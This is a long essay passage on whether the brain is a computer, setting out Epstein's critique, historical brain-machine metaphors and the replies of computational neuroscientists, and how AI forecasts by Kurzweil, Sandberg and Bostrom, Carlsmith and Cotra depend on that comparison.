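# Is the Brain a Computer? The Critiques, the Replies and Forecasts of Reverse-Engineering the Brain

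## The comparison between brains and computers, and the forecasts that depend on it

Since the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s, scientists have often described the brain in computing terms, saying that it processes information, stores memories and runs algorithms. Some researchers mean this as a loose comparison and others mean it literally. The difference matters outside neuroscience because several well-known forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on comparing brains with computers.

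In the *Aeon* essay *The empty brain*, the psychologist Robert Epstein argues that human brains are not computers because they neither process information nor store memories. Many computational neuroscientists, who build mathematical models of nervous systems, reply that brains literally compute, though not the way a laptop does. The disagreement comes partly from the word "computer", which can mean any physical system that could in theory compute every computable function or, more narrowly, a built device that follows a stored program step by step on discrete symbols.

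### Neurons, algorithms and representations

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, which are cells specialised for sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes how they signal. Branches called dendrites receive signals from other neurons, and a long projection called the axon carries signals away. Pumps in the membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside the cell unequal, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical spike travels down the axon.

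The axon ends at a synapse, a junction where a thin gap separates one neuron from the next. The arriving spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and open channels in the receiving cell, pushing that cell's voltage towards or away from its threshold. Modellers often summarise the size of this push in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the past activity of the two cells, so experience can alter how a network of neurons responds. Neurons also signal in other ways, such as through direct electrical junctions and chemicals that spread widely in the tissue. Carlsmith stresses that scientists still understand very little about how all this activity produces behaviour.

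An algorithm is a finite procedure made of elementary operations applied in a set order. Long division is an example, and it is the same procedure whether a clerk or a machine carries it out. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. In Epstein's example, his computer stores the word "dog" as three patterns of eight bits, one for each letter. He also keeps a photograph of his cat on the computer. If he filed it under "dog", the computer would hold a false representation, whereas the state of a stone is neither true nor false.

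Epstein accepts that computers work with algorithms and representations, but he denies that people are born with either or ever develop them. He says experience changes people in an orderly way, and they then act differently. Some critics of the computer comparison also describe the brain as a dynamical system, meaning one whose variables change continuously according to laws, as a planet's position does, without the planet calculating its orbit.

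### Marr's three levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that carries out a task: the problem it solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that implement them.

A child adding 47 and 38 on paper starts with the right-hand column. Since 7 and 8 make 15, the child writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. A simple adding circuit on a chip holds the same two numbers in binary, as 101111 and 100110, with a high voltage for each 1 and a low voltage for each 0. For each column, a small group of transistors takes the two digits and the carry from the column to the right, and produces a digit and a new carry. The result is 1010101, which is 85 in binary.

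The problem is the same in both cases, but the physical parts have almost nothing in common. The algorithms are very similar, since both carry from right to left. Many faster chips work out several carries at once, so their algorithm differs too.

Knowledge at one level therefore does not guarantee knowledge at another. Someone can know that a chip adds without knowing how. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram and a good account of each transistor could build a working copy without noticing that the circuit carries digits when it adds. Forecasters who start from the brain differ in which of these kinds of knowledge they expect people to gain.

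### Forecasts that researchers will find the brain's algorithms

An algorithm forecast is a prediction that researchers will discover the brain's algorithms and build AI from them. The best-known examples come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that "within two decades" people would have "a detailed understanding of how all the regions of the human brain work". He also predicted "effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s". He expected the computing power needed to emulate human intelligence to be available in supercomputers by about 2010 and in machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020. With both the hardware and the software in place, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that human judges exchanging text messages with them could not tell them from people.

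AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil as calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and saying that understanding "the software of intelligence" is even more critical. He expected researchers to gain that understanding through reverse-engineering, by studying a working brain and recovering its principles of operation. He expected this to happen on time because, he wrote, the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and researchers already had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

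Kurzweil's 2005 forecast allows that brains work differently from desktop computers. He devotes part of a chapter to the differences, granting in its headings that the brain's circuits are very slow and massively parallel, that they combine analog and digital phenomena, and that the brain rewires itself. His plan requires that the brain's principles can be discovered and run on other hardware. Neither condition implies that the brain is a computer in the narrow sense.

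In his next book on the subject, *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil claimed to reveal the secret of human thought. Epstein treats the book as a prime example of the thinking he opposes, because in it Kurzweil speculates about the brain's "algorithms" and how it "processes data". When O'Keefe (2013) asked him in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered, "On that question I've consistently said 2029."

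In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029 and the "Singularity", when people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times over, to arrive around 2045. He describes the route to 2029 differently, though, and now says that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, is "re-creating the powers of the neocortex", the outer part of the brain that he associates with higher thought.

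An artificial neural network borrows a little from biology. In the simple version that Kurzweil describes, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs a 1 if the sum passes a threshold. Training runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights after each one to improve the answers. Kurzweil contrasts this with writing explicit rules, which he thinks has a limit because each new rule can interact with all the old ones. Ten rules already have 1,023 possible combinations. A trained network lets its makers "solve problems without understanding them", and he notes that the method predates any detailed knowledge of how biological networks are organised. In 2005 he expected the software to come from understanding the brain, but by 2024 much of it came from training, and the brain was closer to an inspiration for it.

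### Forecasts that engineers will copy a brain

A copying forecast is a prediction that people will scan a brain and run it in software, whether or not anyone understands it. Kurzweil (2000) also described this route, as an alternative to reverse-engineering. He said one could copy a scanned brain "without necessarily understanding the full process", so long as one understood the local processes. As an example, he imagined a scan of his own brain, recreated in 2035, that would act as if it were Ray Kurzweil.

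The fullest early plan came out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) propose to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They call this model an emulation and distinguish it from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it.

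They also state the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t and I its inputs. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives the outputs, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X(t) and rule F simulates the brain if it starts close enough to the brain's state and then gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain.

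The definition is too demanding if applied strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences between the copy and the original grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the noise that a living brain already tolerates.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style closely. But if it were asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make something up, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. To emulate a particular person, engineers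 would therefore have to capture that person's engrams, the lasting physical changes in the brain that underlie particular memories. They would also need a connectome, which is a map of the neurons and their connections, and enough data on how the neurons behave to run the model.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 plan would not require a theory of intelligence, because they see "little need for whole-system understanding". In principle, a database of low-level facts about the brain, plus the local rules for how its parts change from moment to moment, should be enough. The large-scale behaviour should then emerge whether or not the experimenters can explain it. But they add that some understanding of function is necessary in practice, if only to know which data are relevant and to test whether the model is working.

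The roadmap lists the plan's own premises. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must make no difference to behaviour. Researchers must understand the basic components well enough to model them, and a practical computer must be able to run the result. The most important premise is probably "scale separation", the idea that structure below some level of detail doesn't matter. Ordinary computers have this property, since one can reproduce what a chip does by tracking its bits and ignoring the exact currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies keep altering the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulence in this respect.

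The participants in Oxford disagreed about where the cut-off lies. Most put it somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry of metabolism inside cells. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to represent the states and distribution of protein complexes. For the middle range, the group thought a scan would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

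The neuroscientist Randal Koene and the economist Robin Hanson both attended. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, lists them among the contributors to the roadmap and has organised an effort to update it. Epstein names Koene, with Kurzweil and the physicist Stephen Hawking, among those who predict that it will soon be possible to download human minds to a computer. When Hanson announced the roadmap on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he highlighted its remark that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense", and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which emulated people do most of the work. His argument assumes that the copying has succeeded, so it relies on the roadmap's technical premises and adds economic ones.

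### Forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick

A compute-yardstick forecast uses the brain only to estimate how much computing power intelligence needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec made influential early forecasts of this kind. His *Mind Children* (1988) predicted machines that would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century, and his *Robot* (1999) described the robots of the 2040s as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". According to Carlsmith, Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the brain's computing power, plotted the falling price of hardware, and looked for the year when affordable hardware would match the brain. Both knew that software was a separate problem, but Moravec thought that computer power determined the pace of progress.

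Carlsmith's own report isolates the hardware question by estimating how many floating point operations per second (FLOP/s) would suffice to match the brain's performance on cognitive tasks. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. One method is to estimate the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail. Another is to start from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up. A third is to calculate an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase information. He also touches on a fourth, based on how much information moves around the brain.

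Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra explained the simple arithmetic at the core of the mechanistic estimate to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Synapses fire about once a second, and each firing might correspond to one to ten operations. With a hundred trillion synapses (10^14), the upper figure gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Something more complicated may happen inside neurons, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each neuron's internal workings would have to take about a thousand times as many operations as a synapse before they dominated the total.

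Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform the brain's tasks, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He assumes only that a powerful enough computer could perform the same tasks, by whatever means. He says his estimates do not depend on the brain performing anything like floating point operations, or on any other resemblance between brains and computers.

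Cotra's 2020 report adds the computation needed to find the software. She told Filan that older forecasts underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program once a powerful enough computer existed. Machine learning offers a way to estimate how much computation that search would take, because training a network is a search for a program that works. Carlsmith mentions, for example, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

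Cotra's target is "transformative AI", software with an impact like that of the industrial revolution, which she defines as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, says she treats the brain as a "proof of concept", reasoning that some amount of computation went into producing human intelligence, so a comparable amount might produce a machine equivalent. Because nobody knows what to count as the brain's "training", she uses six answers, or anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while it matures, which is about 6 × 10^23 operations over twenty years at 10^15 FLOP/s. The evolution anchor counts everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons.

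Three anchors in the middle of the range assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and extrapolate from the computation used to train existing networks of different sizes. Cotra bases the larger size on a comparison of human inventions with natural ones. Cameras, for example, have fallen short of eyes on several measures, since engineers have had about a century to improve them and evolution has had far longer. She thinks this disadvantage matters more than the fact that the network can be slightly less capable than a person, so she makes it ten times the size of her best guess for the brain. Under the middle anchors, training takes from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, and her whole model spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

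When Cotra posted her draft for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the 2020 results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

### The extraction assumption

Much of the argument over these forecasts stems from the extraction assumption, which is that people can write down what a brain does as algorithms and run them on other hardware. It combines the claim that a brain's abilities do not depend on living tissue with the claim that the brain's work consists of algorithms people can find and state.

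Forecasts that researchers will find the brain's algorithms depend on the whole comparison between brains and computers. If Epstein is right that brains contain no algorithms, the researchers in Kurzweil's 2005 scenario are looking for something that does not exist. Even if he is wrong and the brain is a computer in the broad sense, every available method might fail to find its algorithms by the predicted date.

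Forecasts of copying the brain need the claim about hardware but only a weak version of the claim about description. Somebody has to write down the rules by which neurons and synapses change from one moment to the next, and a program that applies those rules is certainly an algorithm. But the algorithm predicts what the tissue will do, much as an astronomer's program predicts where Mars will be next month, and the tissue need not follow a program any more than Mars does. Sandberg and Bostrom could therefore agree that the brain is a dynamical system without representations without weakening their case much, provided that the brain's laws are computable and a manageable level of detail is enough.

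Epstein's separate objection to copying the brain is that a snapshot of all its neurons would mean nothing outside the body of the brain that produced it. This bears on Sandberg and Bostrom's stated premise that an accurate emulation has to include the brain and only some parts of the body.

Forecasts that use the brain's computing power as a yardstick hardly need the extraction assumption. Carlsmith and Cotra assume that some program can perform as well as a brain, but that program may work nothing like neurons. Their estimates would stand even if nobody ever discovered how a brain works. If a critic showed that chemistry inside neurons does most of the brain's computing, Carlsmith and Cotra would have reason to raise their estimates of the computing power needed. To refute their premise, the critic would have to show that no computer, however powerful, could perform the brain's tasks.

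Kurzweil's forecasts fall under more than one of these headings. His hardware dates use the brain as a yardstick, the software dates he gave in 2005 depend on finding the brain's algorithms, the example he gave in 2000 depends on copying the brain, and his 2024 case relies on trained networks. An objection that defeats his 2005 plan to reverse-engineer the brain may therefore not remove all support for his 2029 date.

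## Historians' argument from earlier comparisons with machines

Scholars compared the brain with fountains, clocks, telegraphs and telephone exchanges before anyone built an electronic computer. They later gave up most of these comparisons, and some historians and critics expect them to give up the computer comparison too. *Evolved biocultural beings (who invented computers)* (2015) argues that the computer is the latest in "a long line of metaphors", each drawn from the most advanced technology of its day, and that nobody has good reason to think this one is right. Epstein uses the same history in his essay. If the argument holds, researchers may be looking for brain algorithms that their successors will no longer believe exist.

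### Fountains, clocks, telegraphs and telephones

Much of this history comes from Matthew Cobb, a biologist at the University of Manchester who also writes about the history of science. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb (2021) writes that for millennia most Western thinkers believed that a fluid or spirit in the nerves produced movement. In the 1630s René Descartes, who had seen hydraulic statues moving in Parisian parks, suggested that the brain and nerves worked in a similar way. But when anatomists cut through nerves, they found no such fluid. In the 1670s the microscopist Jan Swammerdam proposed instead that nerves carried something like a vibration travelling down a plank of wood, though he could not say how this would work.

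According to Peters (2018), in *The Computer Never Was a Brain*, Descartes also took clocks, and the automata that moved and sang for aristocrats, as models of psychological capacities, while still separating people from mechanism. Thomas Hobbes made no such distinction and treated the mind as matter fit for thinking. The anatomist Nicolaus Steno, whom Cowles (2020) quotes in *Peak Brain*, reasoned that since the brain is a machine, the way to understand it is to take it apart and see what the pieces do separately and together.

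By the time the telegraph arrived in the late 1830s, experimenters had been applying electricity to nerves for decades. The inventor Alfred Smee meant the comparison between nerves and telegraphs literally, writing in 1850 that animal bodies "really have electro-telegraphic communication". People also described telegraphs as nerves. *The Telegraphic Body* cites the explorer Alexander von Humboldt, who had studied animal electricity and came to see telegraph cables as the nerves of a society.

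In 1863 the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz compared nerves to telegraph wires. The same kind of wire can ring a bell, explode a mine or move a magnet, depending on the apparatus at its end. Helmholtz argued that all nerves likewise carry the same kind of signal, and that sensations differ because the brain interprets the signals differently. In 1894 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal applied the comparison to a single neuron, with one part that receives currents, another that transmits them and a third that distributes them. He rejected the comparison for the brain as a whole, because a telegraph network is fixed and mental exercise can change a brain.

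The philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain "a kind of central telephonic exchange" that connects incoming excitations with one movement or another, or delays them. A telephone exchange can reroute messages, but Cobb points out that it lacks even simple feedback loops, in which a signal returns to influence its source.

### The model neuron and the first computer designs

The computer comparison began with a mathematical model. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) noted that a neuron either fires or does not, and treated each firing as a statement that is true or false. A model neuron that fires only when two inputs arrive together represents "A and B". One that fires when either input arrives represents "A or B", and an input that blocks firing supplies "not". They showed that logic could describe the behaviour of every such network,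 with some additions for networks that contain loops, and that any logical expression meeting certain conditions describes the behaviour of some network.

McCulloch and Pitts were not copying the latest machine, because work on ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, was only just getting under way when they published their paper in 1943. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the historians Haigh and Priestley identify Alan Turing's 1936 paper, about an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, as one of McCulloch and Pitts's sources. McCulloch and Pitts asserted that their networks, given a tape and a suitable scanner, could compute whatever Turing's machines could.

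Two years later, the model neuron influenced the design of a computer. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) described a computer that would keep its instructions and data in the same memory. He called its parts "organs", and compared its central parts to the associative neurons of the human nervous system and its input and output to sensory and motor neurons. The only work he cited was the 1943 paper. Like that paper, he ignored the more complicated behaviour of neurons, such as the way inputs add up over time, and he noted that vacuum tubes could imitate the simplified neurons. The tubes could react in about a microsecond, compared with roughly a millisecond for a human neuron.

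The brain seems to have influenced mostly the notation of this design. Diagrams of idealised neurons let von Neumann describe the machine's logic without committing to particular electrical parts. The machine was to fetch and carry out its instructions using one arithmetic unit and a single connection to memory. Von Neumann later counted this serial way of working among the main differences between computers and brains.

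He drew up that comparison for a series of lectures at Yale in 1956. Illness prevented him from delivering them, according to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, and the unfinished manuscript appeared after his death. Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, grants that the nervous system looks digital at first sight, because a neuron either emits a pulse or does not, but most of what follows concerns differences. Neurons are far smaller and slower than artificial components, and they work in parallel and with low precision. Small errors build up in a long chain of arithmetic, so a digital machine has to carry many digits. By the same reasoning the brain would need about twelve decimal places, which he thought absolutely implausible. He concluded that nerves use another kind of notation, in which a message's statistical properties carry its meaning and the exact position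 of each pulse matters much less.

Readers have drawn opposite lessons from von Neumann's book. In his foreword to the 2012 edition, Kurzweil credits von Neumann with defining "the essential equivalence of the human brain and a computer" and with a strategy for re-creating the brain's methods. Peters thinks von Neumann wanted to make the analogy work but was too honest about the evidence to do so. Kurzweil can appeal to Turing's result that one universal machine can imitate any other, which would allow a computer to reproduce a brain that works quite differently. But Turing's result is about what computers can do, and the differences von Neumann listed still count against treating the brain as a computer in the narrow sense.

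### How psychologists came to see the mind as a computer

Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, start the history earlier, with people who did calculations for a living. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised people to calculate enormous mathematical tables. A few mathematicians devised the formulas, seven or eight trained people worked in the middle, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage then designed mechanical computers to replace the workers. On this account, psychologists modelled people on a machine that engineers had modelled on people calculating. The neuroscientist Romain Brette similarly argues that the metaphor is circular, because words such as "memory" described minds before they described machines.

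The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon did more than almost anyone to reverse the comparison. He learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of both humans and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. Gigerenzer and Goldstein treat this as an example of their "tools-to-theories heuristic", in which scientists turn a familiar tool into a theory and their colleagues accept the theory once they use the tool too.

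The second step took a long time. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a computer by the mid-1960s, but 56 of the 83 hours it ran each week went on debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the centre ran no simulations of thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists accepted the comparison between mind and computer after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

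Simon agreed with much of this when they sent him their manuscript, but he found it "a bit too one-sided". He replied that only people who were already wondering how to describe humans as information processors could have seen the computer as a model of thinking. He also denied that the idea was a metaphor. He considered a program that simulates human thought to be a psychological theory, with the same standing as a set of equations in physics.

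The history weakens one argument for the computer view, which is that so many scientists accept it. If acceptance followed the spread of personal computers, it is poor evidence that the view is true. But a theory that comes from a tool can still be good. Gigerenzer and Goldstein themselves give the example of signal detection theory, which treats perception as a statistical decision. Psychologists took it from the methods they used to analyse data. The theory led them to record false alarms and misses separately, which earlier perception experiments had not done.

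### Cobb's case that the metaphor is reaching its limits

*The Idea of the Brain* (2020) carries Cobb's history up to the present. Cowles, a historian of science, stresses that Cobb sees ideas travelling in both directions between machines and theories of the brain, rather than new machines simply causing new theories. Cobb also sees value in the computer comparison. According to Science News' *'The Idea of the Brain' explores the evolution of neuroscience*, he holds that metaphors clarify thought. His 2021 article describes how the neuroscientist Eric Kandel used the related metaphor of a circuit. By 1970 Kandel had traced the connections behind a sea slug's gill-withdrawal reflex, and he used circuit diagrams to explain what each part contributed. Neuroscientists drew on the computer metaphor itself for the theory that brains compute to model the present and predict the results of actions.

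Cobb complains that data have accumulated faster than understanding. He points to the lobster's stomach, where a circuit of some thirty neurons can produce very different behaviours, and quite different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Nobody can yet fully explain how this circuit works. He would therefore build a theory on small networks in which researchers can record every cell, and he expects that applying it to the human brain will be "the work of centuries".

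TÜV SÜD's essay *Genealogy of the brain* makes much the same case. It adds that brains evolved over more than five hundred million years without a designer, so there is little reason to expect them to work like machines that people build. It lists mind-reading and uploading a brain to a computer among the "far-fetched things" that people expect of new technology, and contrasts this exuberance with some neuroscientists' uncertainty about where their field should go.

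Cobb also treats the objections to the computer metaphor as a sign that its end is coming. This is one of his weaker reasons, because the objections are as old as the metaphor. Von Neumann raised several himself, and in 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" of Simon to say that machines think, learn and create without defining the terms. The computer view became dominant in psychology after these objections were made.

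### Does the record support the induction?

The argument is that scientists dropped the hydraulic, telegraph and telephone comparisons, and will probably drop the computer comparison too because it is of the same kind. Philosophers of science call this form of reasoning a pessimistic induction. Its usual examples are theories that scientists once held, such as the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston.

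The usual lists of failed metaphors for the brain are somewhat imprecise. Critics like to quote one from the philosopher John Searle, who says that Freud compared the brain to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems and Leibniz compared it to a mill, and that he had heard the Greeks compared it to a catapult. But Leibniz used the mill to argue that no description of the brain's parts would explain thought, so he hardly belongs on a list of people who mistook the brain for the latest machine. Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, concedes that such comparisons have a poor record before defending the one with a computer, but says Freud chose a steam engine instead.

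Gentner and Grudin provide better evidence of change in *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, for which they collected the metaphors psychologists used in one journal from the 1890s onwards. Comparisons with spaces and with living beings were the most common at first and later declined. This confirms that psychologists change their metaphors, but a count of metaphors can't show whether they also discarded what they had learned while using the old ones.

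Scientists kept all or part of several earlier comparisons between the nervous system and machines. The hydraulic theory failed outright because it predicted a fluid that wasn't there. Much more of the telegraph comparison survived. Neurons do signal electrically, and Cajal's receiving, transmitting and distributing parts are still recognisable in modern descriptions of dendrites, axons and their endings. Scientists discarded the fixed network and his suggestion that current passes between cells as it does between two spliced wires, which does not describe the chemical synapses that join most neurons. Physiologists successfully applied engineers' circuit diagrams to the nerve membrane in the 1930s. The holographic theory of memory that the neuroscientist Karl Pribram proposed in 1969 never caught on widely.

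By the 1630s anatomists understood that the heart is a pump. The heart evolved and differs from any manufactured pump, but the description is still accepted because pumping is what the heart does. A comparison between an organ and a machine is therefore not wrong merely because it came from technology or because the organ evolved.

Defenders of the computer view can go further and deny that it belongs with the earlier comparisons with machines. A telegraph is a particular device, whereas Turing's theory describes what any step-by-step procedure can achieve, whatever carries it out. Turing thought that computers and nervous systems both being electrical was a superficial similarity, and pointed out that Babbage's computer was purely mechanical. On this view, replacing silicon chips with another technology would not refute the theory, just as replacing brass cogs did not.

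This reply protects the general theory, but saying that the brain computes then tells us very little about brains, because a planet would also compute its orbit. Simon himself observed that any dynamical system computes some function in Turing's sense, and added that describing it that way is probably not useful.

Narrower claims are more informative, but there is good historical reason to distrust them. Because computers of the 1950s did one thing at a time, Simon found it natural to suppose that people do too, and he helped build a model of memory on that basis. The earlier comparison with the telegraph, whose wires were fixed, is a reason to be wary of turning a feature of one machine into a hypothesis about the brain.

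### What a new metaphor would change in the forecasts

Neuroscientists might replace the computer metaphor but keep the findings they made under it, as their predecessors kept electrical signalling. If the new theory had no place for algorithms, it would most weaken the forecasts that depend on finding the brain's algorithms, although engineers might still learn from what researchers had discovered about particular circuits. Even then, Cobb's lobster example would be a stronger objection to those forecasts than the history of metaphors. Kurzweil had allowed two decades for understanding the whole human brain, and sixteen years later Cobb was still waiting for an explanation of thirty lobster neurons.

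The metaphor may also have made some early forecasters overconfident. The mathematician Claude Shannon used to talk with Turing about simulating an entire human brain, and Cowles quotes him as recalling that "it seemed easier then than it does now".

A forecast can come true even if the theory behind it fails. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain, he expected programmers to extract the strategies of expert players and have the machine apply them faster and with fewer errors. This is the extraction assumption on a small scale. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, through sheer speed of calculation rather than the method Simon expected. Google's AlphaZero, built in 2017, learned by playing millions of games against itself.

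Forecasts about copying the brain depend on physical findings about neurons and synapses, which a new metaphor would not change. Cobb quotes the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who argued in 1974 that even an exact simulation built from a complete wiring diagram would not mean understanding the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom could accept that. A new theory would trouble them mainly if it came with evidence against scale separation.

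Abandoning the computer metaphor would do less to weaken forecasts that rely on trained networks or on the brain's computing power. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Cobb said of artificial neural networks that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Computational neuroscientists interviewed for the same article accept that such networks lose much of the brain's diversity and complexity, but they don't regard this as a problem. Carlsmith's estimate does not depend on the metaphor either, so a change of metaphor alone would not change the estimate.

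## Whether a brain meets any definition of a computer

Much of the current argument over whether the brain is a computer depends on what people mean by "computer". In 2022 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, of the AI company DeepMind, tried to end that argument. They argued that brains are literally computers as computer scientists use the word, but have little in common with computers as most other people use it. Romain Brette, a computational neuroscientist in Paris, replied in *Brains as Computers* (2022) that brains are not literally computers in either sense.

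### Why a thrown ball is not a computer

Richards and Lillicrap begin with mathematics that is older than electronic computers. A function pairs each input with an output, as squaring pairs 3 with 9, and it is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input. In the 1930s Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church needed an exact definition of an algorithm to prove that some mathematical problems have none. Turing based his definition on his imaginary machine with a tape, and Church based his on a system of logic. The definitions looked very different but covered exactly the same functions. Most computer scientists now accept the Church–Turing thesis that no step-by-step procedure can compute any others. For example, no program can determine in every case whether another program will eventually stop, so the function that pairs each program with the right answer is not computable.

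One could then call any physical object a computer if it produces the values of a computable function. Richards and Lillicrap reject this definition because it would include a thrown ball. If someone throws a ball straight up at 10 metres per second, its height in metres after t seconds is 10t − 4.9t², ignoring air resistance. The thrower can work out on paper that the ball will be 5.1 metres up after one second, or throw it and measure. In that sense the ball computes the function, and almost everything else that moves computes some function too.

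Computer scientists talk about DNA computers, quantum computers and analog computers, and they seem to mean it literally, although none of these works like a laptop. They do not call a ball a computer. Richards and Lillicrap think the difference is generality. A ball can produce only the functions that describe its own flight, whereas a computer in the broad sense could in theory compute every computable function, if it did not run out of memory or time. Some devices that plainly compute fall short of this standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) notes that a laptop can do things that a calculator cannot do even in principle.

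### The case that brains are computers

Richards and Lillicrap give three reasons for thinking that brains meet the broad definition. First, brains are physical systems, as nearly all brain scientists accept. Second, a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program by hand, one instruction at a time, limited only by time, memory and energy, as a laptop is. Third, mathematicians have proved that artificial neural networks can compute any computable function, and real circuits of neurons are probably at least as capable.

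A ball is physical too, so the case for calling the brain a computer rests on the other two reasons. People do follow programs by hand, so the pencil-and-paper argument is hard to deny, but it applies only to educated people, not to cats or babies. The argument from neural networks would cover cats too, but it infers what living tissue could do from what a mathematical model can do.

Richards and Lillicrap concede that brains are not computers in the narrow sense. Brains do a huge number of things at once, store information in patterns spread over many neurons rather than as discrete symbols in numbered locations, and constantly act on the world that supplies their inputs. The exceptions are long division and sorting a list, which people do in discrete steps. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2026) similarly describes what each region of the brain computes in *Brain Computations and Principles;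 and AI*, and argues that these computations are very different from those in AI.

Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the whole debate is semantic and that scientists should ask what kind of computer the brain is. Gomez-Marin (2022), in *Metaphors We Live By*, objects that "it is just semantics" is a stupid way to stop a conversation, since meaning is what matters. He adds that the word "computer" is partly an accident. French speakers say *ordinateur* because IBM's French marketing team wanted to distinguish its new machine from existing calculators in 1955. The French word suggests organising rather than computing.

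In 2015, the psychologist Gary Marcus made a less formal case that the brain is a computer. He thought critics were objecting only to a narrow sense of the word "computer". Some critics said that brains work in parallel while computers do one thing at a time. Marcus replied that desktop computers have always done some things in parallel and that chip makers keep making them do more. Others said that brains are analog, meaning that they work with smoothly varying quantities. He replied that most early computers were analog too, and that nobody yet knows whether brains are analog, digital or a mixture. He accepted that computers lack emotions, but argued that computation could still produce them, because the brain regions that regulate emotion seem to work much like the rest of the brain.

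These replies answer some bad objections but don't show that the brain computes. Marcus's positive proposal, developed with Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean, is more specific. They started from the field programmable gate array, a chip made of many blocks that an engineer can set up separately, so that one does arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. The brain might similarly combine a limited set of basic operations, such as building sequences, retrieving memories and routing information. Researchers would first explain how neurons carry out these operations and then how the operations produce behaviour. The proposal is wrong if no such set exists, which makes it a better scientific claim than saying only that the brain computes.

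### Brette's objection that nobody programs a brain

Brette thinks that a computer is something that someone can program, and that a program is a set of explicit instructions that fully specifies in advance what the system will do. A gate array qualifies because an engineer decides what each of its blocks will do. In his view, the phrase "can in theory" in the broad definition hides this requirement. He imagines an unlimited pile of electronic components. An engineer could build a circuit from the pile to compute any computable function, yet nobody would call the pile a computer. Brette argues that the proofs about neural networks have the same gap, since someone has to choose the connections.

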